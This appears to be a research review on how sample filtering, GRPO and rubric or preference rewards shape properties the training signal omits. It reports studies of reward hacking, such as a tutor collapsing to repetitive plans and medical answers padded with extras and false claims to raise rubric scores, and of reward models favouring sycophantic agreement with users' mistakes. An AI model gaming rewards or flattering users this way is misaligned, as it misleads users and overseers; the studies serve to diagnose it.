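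A filter that ranks responses can keep changing the model after the first round. If the model imitates the kept samples perfectly, keeping the best-scoring half in each of three rounds is equivalent to keeping the best eighth of the original samples once. Suppose length and score follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and length has a standard deviation of 50 words. Average length is then 20 words above the original after one round, 32 after two and 41 after three. The increases shrink because the kept samples vary less each time. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) also warns about this loss of variety.

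Repeatedly training a model on unfiltered output doesn't reliably strengthen its tendencies. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then in each cycle trained the original model on unfiltered output from the latest finetuned one. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials with generated documents. Traits did grow reliably when preference training favoured the latest model's responses over the original's and each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. They rarely grew when each cycle of preference training restarted from the original weights. None of the experiments filtered samples for a different property, so they don't directly test whether changes compound in a property the filter ignores.

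Repeated rounds can also compound an improvement. On the 73 training problems that Chaudhry's starting model sometimes solved, three rounds of filtered training reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for one round and 77.8% for GRPO. GRPO learned from failures as well as successes, but it also drew fresh samples 300 times rather than three, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

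### A tutor trained on responses with perfect scores

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested training on responses they had constructed to get the highest possible score on a metric, rather than on filtered samples. The study is therefore an extreme case of selection.

The tutor planned five learning activities for a student described in a short narrative. For each activity, it chose one of four options on each of five questions, such as how difficult the content should be and how much support to give. The researchers used tables based on theories of learning to score each choice from −1 to +1 for how well it suited the student, and the metric was the average of all 25 scores. They first tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 scenarios, where it averaged +0.29. Because Gemini's weights are closed, they fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B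 on 589 scenarios from the conditions where Gemini had done worst.

Thirty-one educators, all graduate students with a prior degree in education, rated plans for 38 scenarios from 1 to 5 in two rounds. They didn't know which plans came from the fine-tuned model. In the second round, the fine-tuned model's plans replaced Gemini's for the 30 scenarios with the lowest scores, while the plans for the other eight stayed the same as a control. For the 30 scenarios with new plans, the metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42, but the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Ratings of the control plans barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.51, so the raters had not simply become harsher.

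The fine-tuned model gave the same five choices for every activity in a plan. This repetition gets the highest possible score because the metric scores each activity separately, as if the student never changed. For a student who is building a skill and needs to remember and understand the material, repeated practice scores 0.75 and building a first mental picture of the topic scores 0.25. Five rounds of practice average 0.75, but replacing the first round with building the mental picture lowers the average to 0.65. The metric left out variety and progression, and every training response lacked both.

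The collapse also occurred in all 200 scenarios that the model had not trained on. The model chose repeated practice as the type of task for every student, whatever their situation. Its score on that question fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four questions raised its overall score from 0.30 to 0.42, which hid the drop.

Switching from Gemini to Qwen did not cause the repetition. Before fine-tuning, Qwen's plans for the 30 scenarios had almost the same metric score and variety as Gemini's, and none repeated the same choices throughout. A filter applied to Qwen's own samples therefore could not have selected a fully repetitive plan, though it might have favoured the more repetitive ones. No educator rated Qwen's original plans, so the evidence that they were as good as Gemini's is indirect.

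It is unclear how much of the fall in ratings came from repetition. The training responses paired each choice with a stock description, and the fine-tuned model copied 748 of its 750 descriptions from these word for word, so they no longer mentioned the student. When educators named the weakest aspect of a fine-tuned plan, 19 to 25% of their comments mentioned monotony. The plans that drew those comments had an average rating of 2.2, but the other fine-tuned plans still averaged only 3.2. The metric was also doubtful from the start, since the educators had rated Gemini's lowest-scoring and highest-scoring plans about equally.

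The researchers also trained four variants to preserve diversity. Each training response corrected only one of the five questions and left the model's other choices unchanged. On the 589 training scenarios, untrained Qwen scored 0.185 and the fully corrected model about 0.40. Three variants scored between 0.20 and 0.25, and the fourth fell to 0.10. The researchers conclude that, in practice, a model can score high only by collapsing the sequence. These variants are weak evidence for that, because correcting one question in five should produce only about a fifth of the gain. The reported amount of repetition in their training data also suggests that the corrected choice was the same in all five activities.

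When the researchers rescored the plans with a student who progresses between activities, the fine-tuned model's advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 but did not reverse. Removing the reward for repetition was therefore not enough to bring the metric in line with the educators' judgments.

Finally, the researchers found that 75% to 93% of the total squared change in the weights was in the output projection, the last matrix, which converts the model's internal state into scores for each possible next token. For the diversity-preserving variants, the share was 41% to 80%. Together with the copied descriptions, this suggests that the model had mostly memorised what to write instead of learning to adapt a plan to a student. The two kinds of training also changed the weights in largely different directions. The researchers take this as a sign that the higher score and the collapse can be separated,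 but they have not yet tried to remove one while keeping the other.

### A rising average and a falling score

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model with 7 billion parameters, compares training runs that started from the same base model but used three versions of the same pool of instruction data. The first version had only basic formatting checks. The second dropped examples that a quality check had flagged for review or deletion, and the third kept only those that passed the strictest checks on quality, style and capability.

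| | Minimal processing | Broader filtering | Strictest filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 2.08 million | 1.83 million | 1.15 million |
| IFEval, following instructions | 72.64 | 71.20 | 71.94 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 74.12 | 77.63 | 75.43 |
| BBH, varied reasoning | 58.49 | 65.08 | 68.59 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 72.63 | 70.60 | 71.50 |
| HumanEval+, coding | 73.78 | 65.00 | 67.56 |
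| MBPP+, coding | 55.03 | 58.36 | 57.94 |
| Average | 67.78 | 67.98 | 68.83 |

The strictest filter raised the average across six benchmarks by about one point, and the developers conclude that data quality matters more than volume. The whole gain came from BBH, which rose 10.1 points, while the average of the other five fell from 69.6 to 68.9. The HumanEval+ score fell 6.2 points, but the score on the other coding benchmark, MBPP+, rose 2.9, so filtering did not weaken coding in general. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the drop amounts to about ten of them, and the developers give no margin of error. The score fell further under the milder filter. These comparisons are between fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether any score fell below the base model's. The training data also came from an existing pool, not from the model's own samples.

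### Filters that did no harm

Filtering can protect a model from its own bad samples. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6 on 1,181 samples the model had generated, with and without a quality filter. The filtered version scored higher on all five benchmarks, averaging 0.421 against 0.205 for the unfiltered version, and its average also beat the starting model's. The unfiltered samples were poor enough to damage the model's existing abilities, so filtering improved much more than the property the filter checked.

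*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) filters training examples to preserve a range of possible solutions for later reinforcement learning. At each training step, the method skips the examples on which the model has improved most, measured by how far their loss has fallen since fine-tuning began. The paper compares this method with standard supervised fine-tuning in 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose in 15 combinations, by up to 16.8 points. Accuracy on a single attempt rose in nine combinations and fell by up to 2.8 points in the other nine.

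An ordinary filter permanently discards responses that fail a check, and the model then imitates whatever else the passing responses have in common. TailSFT skips examples without checking their quality, and a skipped example can return at a later step. It limits how far the model moves toward any one response, because such movement resembles the repeated fitting that caused trouble for Sumit and colleagues. When Malladi and colleagues followed both kinds of fine-tuning with GRPO, the models that started with TailSFT were 1.2 to 3.9 points more accurate on a single attempt in all five comparisons. The tests covered only correctness in mathematics and code, so it is unknown whether TailSFT also preserves brevity or frankness.

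## Why rare properties and combined filters leave little training data

A developer who wants to preserve brevity and frankness can filter for them as well as for completeness. But each added filter discards more samples, and a few together can discard nearly all of them.

### How acceptance rates combine

Suppose that 60% of the summariser's samples are accurate, 50% are brief, 40% are complete and 10% are frank about uncertainty. If these properties are independent, the joint acceptance rate is

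0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.012

or 1.2%. The model has to write about 83 summaries for each one that passes. With 64 samples for each of 10,000 reports, the developer pays for 640,000 summaries and keeps about 7,680. If every report has the same 1.2% rate, the chance that at least one of its 64 summaries passes is 1 − 0.988⁶⁴, or about 54%. The other 4,600 or so reports contribute nothing. Without the frankness filter, the developer would keep 76,800 summaries, and almost every report would contribute some.

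When the properties depend on one another, the joint rate can lie anywhere between two bounds. The upper bound is the lowest separate rate, which is 10% here, and the joint rate reaches it only if every frank summary also passes the other filters. The lower bound is 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, or zero if that is negative. The failure rates here add up to 240%, so there may be no summary that passes every filter. Dependence matters much less when the filters are lenient. Four filters that each pass 95% of samples jointly pass between 80% and 95%.

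For two filters, the joint rate is the product of the separate rates plus the covariance. In the running example, 40% of summaries are complete, 50% are brief and the covariance is −0.10, so 10% pass both filters instead of the 20% that would pass if the two properties were independent. If accuracy and frankness are independent of these two and of each other, the joint rate for all four falls from 1.2% to 0.6%, and the developer keeps 3,840 summaries.

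Some filters leave plenty of training data. *Aryabhata* (2025), which introduced a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam in mathematics, sampled four responses per question and checked only the final answer. It kept about 350,000 responses to about 100,000 questions, an average of 3.5 out of four.

Requirements that are each easy to meet can still be hard to meet together. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark for models that write code, reports that most of the leading models it tested scored below 50 out of 100 for following every instruction when there were three or more. It attributes the drop to the success rates for each instruction multiplying together. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *When Instructions Multiply* by giving models writing tasks with up to ten instructions, such as using a keyword or staying under a length limit. A program checked each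 instruction, and the researchers multiplied the separate success rates to predict how often a response would follow them all.

Multiplying the separate rates gave a good prediction only when Harada and colleagues measured those rates on the same responses. The average error was then 4 percentage points for five instructions and 2 points for ten. When they measured each rate with that instruction given alone, the errors were 21 and 34 points, because extra instructions made the others harder to follow. In a similar test on code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within a length limit 97% of the time when that was the only style instruction, but 2% when it was given with five others. A developer who plans to ask for brevity and frankness in the same prompt therefore can't estimate the yield from separate trials. Harada and colleagues chose instructions that don't conflict, so their results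 don't show that multiplication would work for properties that compete, such as completeness and brevity.

A judge's mistakes also make up more of the kept set when good examples are rare. For example, a judge might pass every summary that meets all four criteria and 2% of those that don't. If 1.2% of summaries meet all four, it passes 7,680 good summaries and about 12,600 bad ones, so 62% of the kept set is bad. If 40% met all four, only 3% of the kept set would be bad. Real judges can be much more lenient. On responses to prompts with five instructions, a GPT-4o judge marked 81.5% as following them all, while Harada and colleagues' program marked 57.4%.

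The same arithmetic applies to image generation. *Mining Multi-Label Samples from Single Positive Labels* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a "joint class" as the images that have certain attributes and lack all the others on a list. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 such classes, so the average class holds less than 0.1% of the images. The paper's method samples from a joint class by generating images and accepting or rejecting each one, so the time it takes is inversely proportional to the share of generated images that belong to the class.

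A developer who records how many samples remain after each filter can see which one causes the shortage. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports these counts for the training data of a model that grades other models' responses. The data began as 20,000 examples, each with an explanation and a score written by a reasoning model. The first filter removed examples whose score disagreed with the known label, leaving about 14,000 (70%). The second removed examples that a small model had scored correctly in all five attempts, leaving about 4,000, or 29% of those that passed the first filter and 20% of the original set.

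### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

The 54% figure assumes that every report has the same acceptance rate. If 1,000 reports instead have a rate of 10% and the other 9,000 a rate of about 0.22%, the average is still 1.2% and the developer still keeps about 7,680 summaries, but 6,400 of them come from the 1,000 reports with the higher rate. Only about 22% of all reports contribute at least one summary. For a given average rate, differences in acceptance rate between prompts always reduce the expected number of prompts that contribute.

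Combining filters widens these differences. If short reports pass each of four filters twice as often as long ones, and the filters are independent within each group, short reports pass all four 16 times as often.

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in MetaMathQA, a widely used training set. Its creators had GPT-3.5 answer problems from the competition-mathematics collection MATH and kept the correct responses. The hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels contained the most problems but supplied only 10.5% of the kept responses, and 51.1% of the problems at that level had no new response in the set. The bias was weaker on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, because most of those were easy enough to yield correct responses. Tong and colleagues attribute the bias to drawing the same number of samples for every problem.

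*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a model training on its own responses. The model, Qwen2-VL-7B, takes images as well as text, and was given 7,980 mathematics problems spread fairly evenly over five difficulty levels. The easiest level accounted for 51.1% of its correct responses (by coincidence the same figure as in *DART-Math*), and the hardest was nearly absent.

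Guo and colleagues ran five rounds of training, each time sampling from the latest model and retraining the original one on the correct responses. Problems that the model always solved took up a growing share of the data, while those it solved one time in four took up a shrinking share. The filter checked only the final answer, but response length changed too. Responses to the hardest problems were the longest in the first round, but by the fifth they had shrunk by 56.5% to an average of 136 tokens and were the shortest. Responses to the easiest problems stayed about the same length. A developer who logged only the overall average length would have missed how uneven the change was.

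The bias limited the gains from training but didn't cancel them. With eight samples per problem, accuracy on a test of similar problems rose from 23.7% to 42.8% after five rounds. When the data was rebalanced in four different ways, accuracy reached between 44.7% and 45.8%, so the imbalance reduced a possible gain of about 22 points by 2 to 3 points.

Some pipelines deliberately remove the hardest prompts. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a training method for models that control physical agents, samples several responses to each prompt and excludes the prompt if none is correct, on the grounds that such tasks are too far beyond the model's current ability. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) similarly drops questions with no correct response in eight samples, because preference training needs at least one correct and one incorrect response to each question.

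Treating prompts with no accepted samples as too hard makes sense for correctness, but it would be misleading for a rare combination of properties. If every report has a joint acceptance rate of 1.2%, 91% of reports will have no accepted summary among eight samples. A developer who discarded these would lose ordinary reports that failed only by chance.

### Rare properties in reinforcement learning

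Reinforcement learning doesn't need a stock of accepted samples, but it still needs samples in which the property varies. GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so a yes-or-no property gives no signal if every response in the group has it or every response lacks it. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of this as

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

where p is the share of responses with the property and G is the size of the group. For a property found in 1% of responses and groups of eight, the result is about 92%.

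Adding such a property to the reward therefore changes few of the updates. Suppose the summariser's reward is completeness plus frankness, and 1% of its summaries are frank. In 92% of groups every summary gets zero for frankness, so the update is the same as if the developer had left frankness out. Most of the remaining groups contain one frank summary. If frankness were the whole reward, that summary would have an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. This signal is strong, but it comes from a single sample, and training also reinforces whatever else is unusual about it.

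*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a run in which a model learning to answer questions from stored memories never earned the rare part of its reward. It could earn 1 point for matching the reference answer exactly and up to 0.2 for using the right format. With groups of four, the matching score stayed at zero for several hundred steps, so nothing in the reward favoured a better answer. The researchers then gave partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, and the average task score reached 0.23 by the fifth step.

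Very common properties have the same problem as very rare ones. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports on a 9-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K with groups of four answers. In 69% of the 800 logged groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the group gave no signal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) summarises earlier research that found this share varies greatly between tasks. In a run that mixes several tasks, those of medium difficulty will therefore supply most of the updates. Unlike filtered training, which favours the easiest prompts, GRPO loses the easiest prompts as well as the hardest.

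A group can also give a clear signal about one property while containing no example of a rare, desirable kind of response. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived the probability of this. Suppose 40% of summaries are complete, and 1% of all summaries are both complete and frank. The chance that a group of N summaries includes complete and incomplete ones, but none that is both complete and frank, is

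(1 − 0.01)ᴺ − (0.40 − 0.01)ᴺ − (1 − 0.40)ᴺ

| Group size | Chance of a signal about completeness with no complete and frank example |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47% |
| 8 | 91% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 256 | 8% |

Groups of two often give no signal, and groups of 256 usually include the rare summaries. Groups of eight are the worst of these sizes, because nearly all of them reinforce complete summaries that aren't frank. Limited computing power often keeps groups near eight.

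Plyusov and colleagues simulated a simplified model with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on fewer actions. Similarly, in their language-model experiments on competition mathematics, groups of eight produced higher accuracy on a single attempt than groups of two, but a lower chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts. These experiments measured the variety of correct solutions rather than properties such as frankness, but if the frank summaries are a rare subset of the complete ones, they could lose probability in the same way.

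### How much small data sets hurt

A low yield would matter less if a hundred good examples were enough, and *STORM-BORN* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that they can be. The researchers used several language models to extract about 2,000 mathematical derivations from recent papers. Mathematicians then judged whether each problem was clear and required complex reasoning, and whether its derivation was correct and showed enough of the thinking. They kept 100, or 5%, after repairing some borderline cases. To compare quality with quantity, the researchers relaxed the criteria to make larger sets and trained Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on each. The scores below are percentages of problems solved, with or without worked examples in the prompt.

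| Training set | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, 8 examples | MATH, no examples | MATH, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.96 | 14.33 | 1.60 | 4.44 |
| Best 100 | 8.80 | 16.98 | 2.60 | 4.56 |
| Best 500 | 8.11 | 15.09 | 2.40 | 4.52 |
| All 2,000 | 6.70 | 14.87 | 2.28 | 4.46 |
| Full uncurated set | 5.16 | 14.10 | 2.58 | 4.92 |

Training on the best 100 derivations gave the highest score on three of the four tests. Training on either of the two largest sets lowered the first GSM8K score below the starting model's. But most of the differences are small. The gain from 7.96 to 8.80 is about 11 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. The larger sets also contained worse examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on 2,000 derivations as good as the best 100 would have produced higher scores.

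The 100 training examples improved a newer model, Llama 3 8B, when the prompt contained no worked examples, but made it worse when the prompt did. Its GSM8K score rose from 15.4% to 42.9% without worked examples and fell from 50.3% to 45.5% with eight. Its MATH score rose from 0.1% to 8.0% without worked examples and fell from 17.1% to 13.8% with four. The starting model could already solve half of the GSM8K problems when the prompt showed it how to answer, so training probably taught it more about presenting answers than about mathematics.

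Even a set of 300,000 examples can be too small. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that reasons about two responses before choosing the better one. In each round of self-training, the model labelled 750,000 new examples. The researchers removed those that were too long or malformed, then kept the ones on which the model was most confident. Keeping 500,000 per round gave the best results on two benchmarks. The researchers attribute the worse results from keeping 700,000 to wrong labels, and those from keeping 300,000 to a lack of information. The smaller set may also have been less varied, since a stricter confidence threshold tends to favour easy examples.

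These results are compatible if the amount of data needed depends on how much the model has to learn. A model that can already write frank summaries may need only a few examples to do so more often. Learning to judge responses on a wide range of subjects takes far more examples. In the *Hint Tuning* comparison, the larger unfiltered set produced the better model, so stricter filtering does not always make up for lost examples.

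A small set can also differ by chance from the model's usual output in properties that no filter checks. If half of all acceptable summaries use headings, the share with headings could easily be 40% or 60% in a random sample of 100 accepted summaries, but it will usually be within about one point of 50% in a sample of 7,680. Developers also tend to make more passes over a small set, and repeated passes were the main cause of the lost variety in the experiments by Sumit and colleagues.

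### The temptation to drop the rare filter

The easiest way to get more data is to remove the filter that rejects the most samples. Harada and colleagues made a similar choice when they built their benchmark, starting with 25 instructions and dropping ten that were hard to combine with others or that models rarely followed. This was reasonable for testing how performance changes with the number of instructions, but a developer who did the same with training data would leave out the properties that the model most often lacks.

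The selection identity implies that a dropped property regresses if it is less common among the samples that pass the remaining filters than among all samples. If 10% of all summaries are frank and frankness is independent of the other three properties, then 10% of the summaries kept without the frankness filter will be frank too. The developer gives up an improvement, but selection alone doesn't make the model less frank than before. If instead only 6% of the summaries that pass the other three filters are frank, requiring all four properties leaves 4,608 of the 640,000 samples rather than 7,680. Dropping the frankness filter leaves 76,800 samples, but training on them pulls the model's frankness down from 10% toward 6%.

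If 15% of the summaries that pass the other filters were frank, the full set of filters would leave 11,520 summaries, and dropping the frankness filter would raise frankness. So if each filter's separate acceptance rate is held fixed, a developer has the strongest reason to drop a filter in the cases where dropping it does harm.

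## What reinforcement learning on rubrics and human preferences does to the properties they omit

A rubric gives most of the credit to a response that meets three requirements out of four, whereas a filter discards it. Developers can therefore use rubrics to train for rare combinations of properties without first finding examples that have them all. But partial credit also lets a response make up for a missed criterion by meeting others, and a rubric gives no credit for properties it omits.

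### How a rubric becomes a reward

The weights in a rubric are positive for things a response should do and negative for things it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the judge model's marks into a reward as follows:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / (weight of all criteria)

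Negative weights count by their size, so the reward lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a patient asks why her haemoglobin has fallen during pregnancy, and the model writes a short answer and a long one.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Lists at least three symptoms of anaemia | 3 | No | Yes |
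| Advises seeing a healthcare provider | 2 | No | Yes |
| Contains a medically incorrect statement | −1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 6/11 = 0.55 | 10/11 = 0.91 |

The short answer explains only the cause. The long one adds a list of symptoms, a disclaimer and a false claim, and gets a much higher reward. The reward gives correctness too little weight, since the false claim lowers the score by only 0.09. The reward also leaves out brevity, so the long answer would score 0.91 at any length.

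### Higher rubric scores and lower ratings

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. In each domain, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to compute the reward, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers checked both judges against a panel of three leading models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In about 92% of cases, the stronger judge agreed with the panel's majority on whether a response met a criterion. The weak judge agreed in 83% of cases in medicine and 76% in science.

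For the run with the stronger judge, the panel then compared the model's responses to 500 medical prompts before and after training. When given the rubric, the panel models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting model's response on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric. The results are below, with changes calculated from unrounded ratings.

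| Property | Starting model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. All three panel models rated the responses higher for completeness but lower for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

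To look for a cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria in 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, which take one stock sentence, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

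Mahmoud and colleagues argue that this imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer could be bloated, misleading or subtly false. Nearly half the weight in these rubrics was for specific factual statements, so the reward partly depended on correctness. But a false claim about something the rubric didn't cover usually wouldn't lower the score.

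The trained model seems to have made more claims at about the same rate of error, which still leaves a patient with more false statements to act on. When the researchers followed individual prompts through training, responses that met more of the inclusion criteria also contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false showed almost no correlation with meeting those criteria.

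### How strong the evidence is

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about the cause as correlational. They did not test the explanation directly by retraining the model with more weight on avoiding errors. They also ran each setting with only one random seed, so the size of the decline could differ in a repeat run.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions to rate the five specific properties before giving an overall score, to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The 78.4% preference for the starting model therefore depends partly on how much these instructions emphasise accuracy and brevity. The evidence that conciseness fell is stronger, because response length nearly tripled.

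The ratings fell less on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Conciseness dropped by 1.38 points and overall quality by 0.24. The smaller fall probably comes from the prompts, on which responses grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content (22.5% instead of 8.6%), but that can't explain the difference, because the model had trained on the same RubricHub rubrics as before and the judges saw no rubric.

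### Errors by the judge

A judge that misapplies the rubric causes a separate problem. To measure it, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run. A typical error was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The researchers also propose a warning sign that needs no panel, the "self-internalization gap", computed from the model's own probabilities.

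*MetaRubric* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Qwen3-8B's reward rose during training, but its responses to held-out prompts met less of the rubrics, according to three stronger judges. Training exploited a faulty metric, and the obvious fix is a better judge. But in the pregnancy example, even a perfect judge would prefer the long answer.

A stronger judge reduced the damage in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Across the four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The declines with the stronger judge are an upper estimate of the harm from the rubrics themselves, since that judge also made some errors.

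### Omission or addition?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) confirms the reversal with three seeds and two model sizes, but disputes the cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and tested it on HealthBench. "Coverage" is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, the kind that training rewards. "Appropriateness" is the score on physicians' consensus criteria that were not part of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' consensus criteria.

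The researchers blame adding up the scores for each criterion, because a response can make up the points it loses for a missed decision by including easy extras. Before training, they tested this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
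| Recommend an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |

Deleting the most important advice changed the reward no more than paraphrasing did. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by dropping that advice and naming one more condition.

They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria combine. When a group of related criteria earned credit only if the response met all of them, appropriateness ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't account for the decline. Changing the weights left it at 25.3.

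These results show that addition contributes to the harm, but grouping recovered only about a third of the 28 points lost. The researchers acknowledge that no criterion forbids burying the decision under unrequested material or adding a needless test, so these omissions could account for much of the rest. The two explanations overlap, because a list with no penalty for excess makes easy extras worth adding.

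Training a model to imitate RubricHub's example responses, without reinforcement learning, raised its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 66.3. But at the 8-billion-parameter size, imitation lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, by 12 points, while rubric training raised it by 6.9.

The effect also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved, though they suggest that a model may work new material into the text instead of appending it. In science, one judge that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, while another preferred it in 90%. One such judge's preference is therefore weak evidence of a regression, although in medicine both judges preferred the untrained model.

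### When conciseness is in the rubric

A property can also fail to improve when the rubric includes it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 chat prompts from RubricHub and tracked the score separately for five groups of criteria: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score kept rising, but the communication style score stagnated.

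The groups overlap, since a response that follows instructions better may also communicate better. After the researchers removed this overlap statistically, communication style and factual reliability both showed a clear decline. They traced the decline in style to responses that listed irrelevant or redundant material to meet more criteria. Scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily as the total score rose, though the paper only plots this fall and doesn't state its size. Between steps 400 and 600, the average response grew by 38%.

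The reward included conciseness but underweighted it. Conciseness made up about a third of the weight of communication style, which was one of the five groups. A weight this small may not offset all the other criteria that longer responses meet more often, as with brevity in the summariser example.

Overall quality did not fall below its starting level in this experiment. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares responses to difficult chat prompts, the model began at 61.75, peaked at 70.79 and averaged 67.41 over the last third of training. A developer might accept longer responses in return for that gain, but stopping training earlier would have been better. Xia and colleagues also found that their FRDA method, which gives each group of criteria equal influence on the update, preserved conciseness better.

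### What human raters reward without meaning to

A reward model trained on human preferences has no written criteria, so it can learn to reward any feature that is more common in the preferred responses.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. In 2,500 comparisons sampled from a widely used training set, when only one of the two responses had list formatting, raters chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then rewrote responses to strengthen one feature at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. Having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with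 people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward model's (+0.36).

So a small bias in the training data can become much larger in the reward model. Lists were a partial exception. Reward models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, but people's preferences mostly matched those scores, so more lists after training don't necessarily make responses worse. Reward models favored longer responses less strongly, at 60.1%, but people's preferences matched those scores less often.

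An older study, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), suggests that preference data can also correct an unwanted tendency. It examined a small reward model before and after training on 160,800 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The extra reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, while harmless text went from a penalty of 0.85 to a bonus of 2.09. After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the pairs.

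Agreeing with the user is a more serious problem when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues used questions in which the user had suggested a false answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the others.

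Preference training can make a model more truthful on most prompts and more sycophantic on the rest. In one test, a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than the supervised model did. This can happen even if sycophancy increases on only a minority of prompts, provided that the difference in reward between agreeing and correcting is larger on those prompts, or that the model is less sure of its answers to them and so varies more between the two.

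When raters reward agreement with a mistake, they may find the supportive answer more pleasant, or they may share the user's misconception and take the correction for an error. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second effect is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this. Sycophancy also appears outside experiments, as in the 2025 GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

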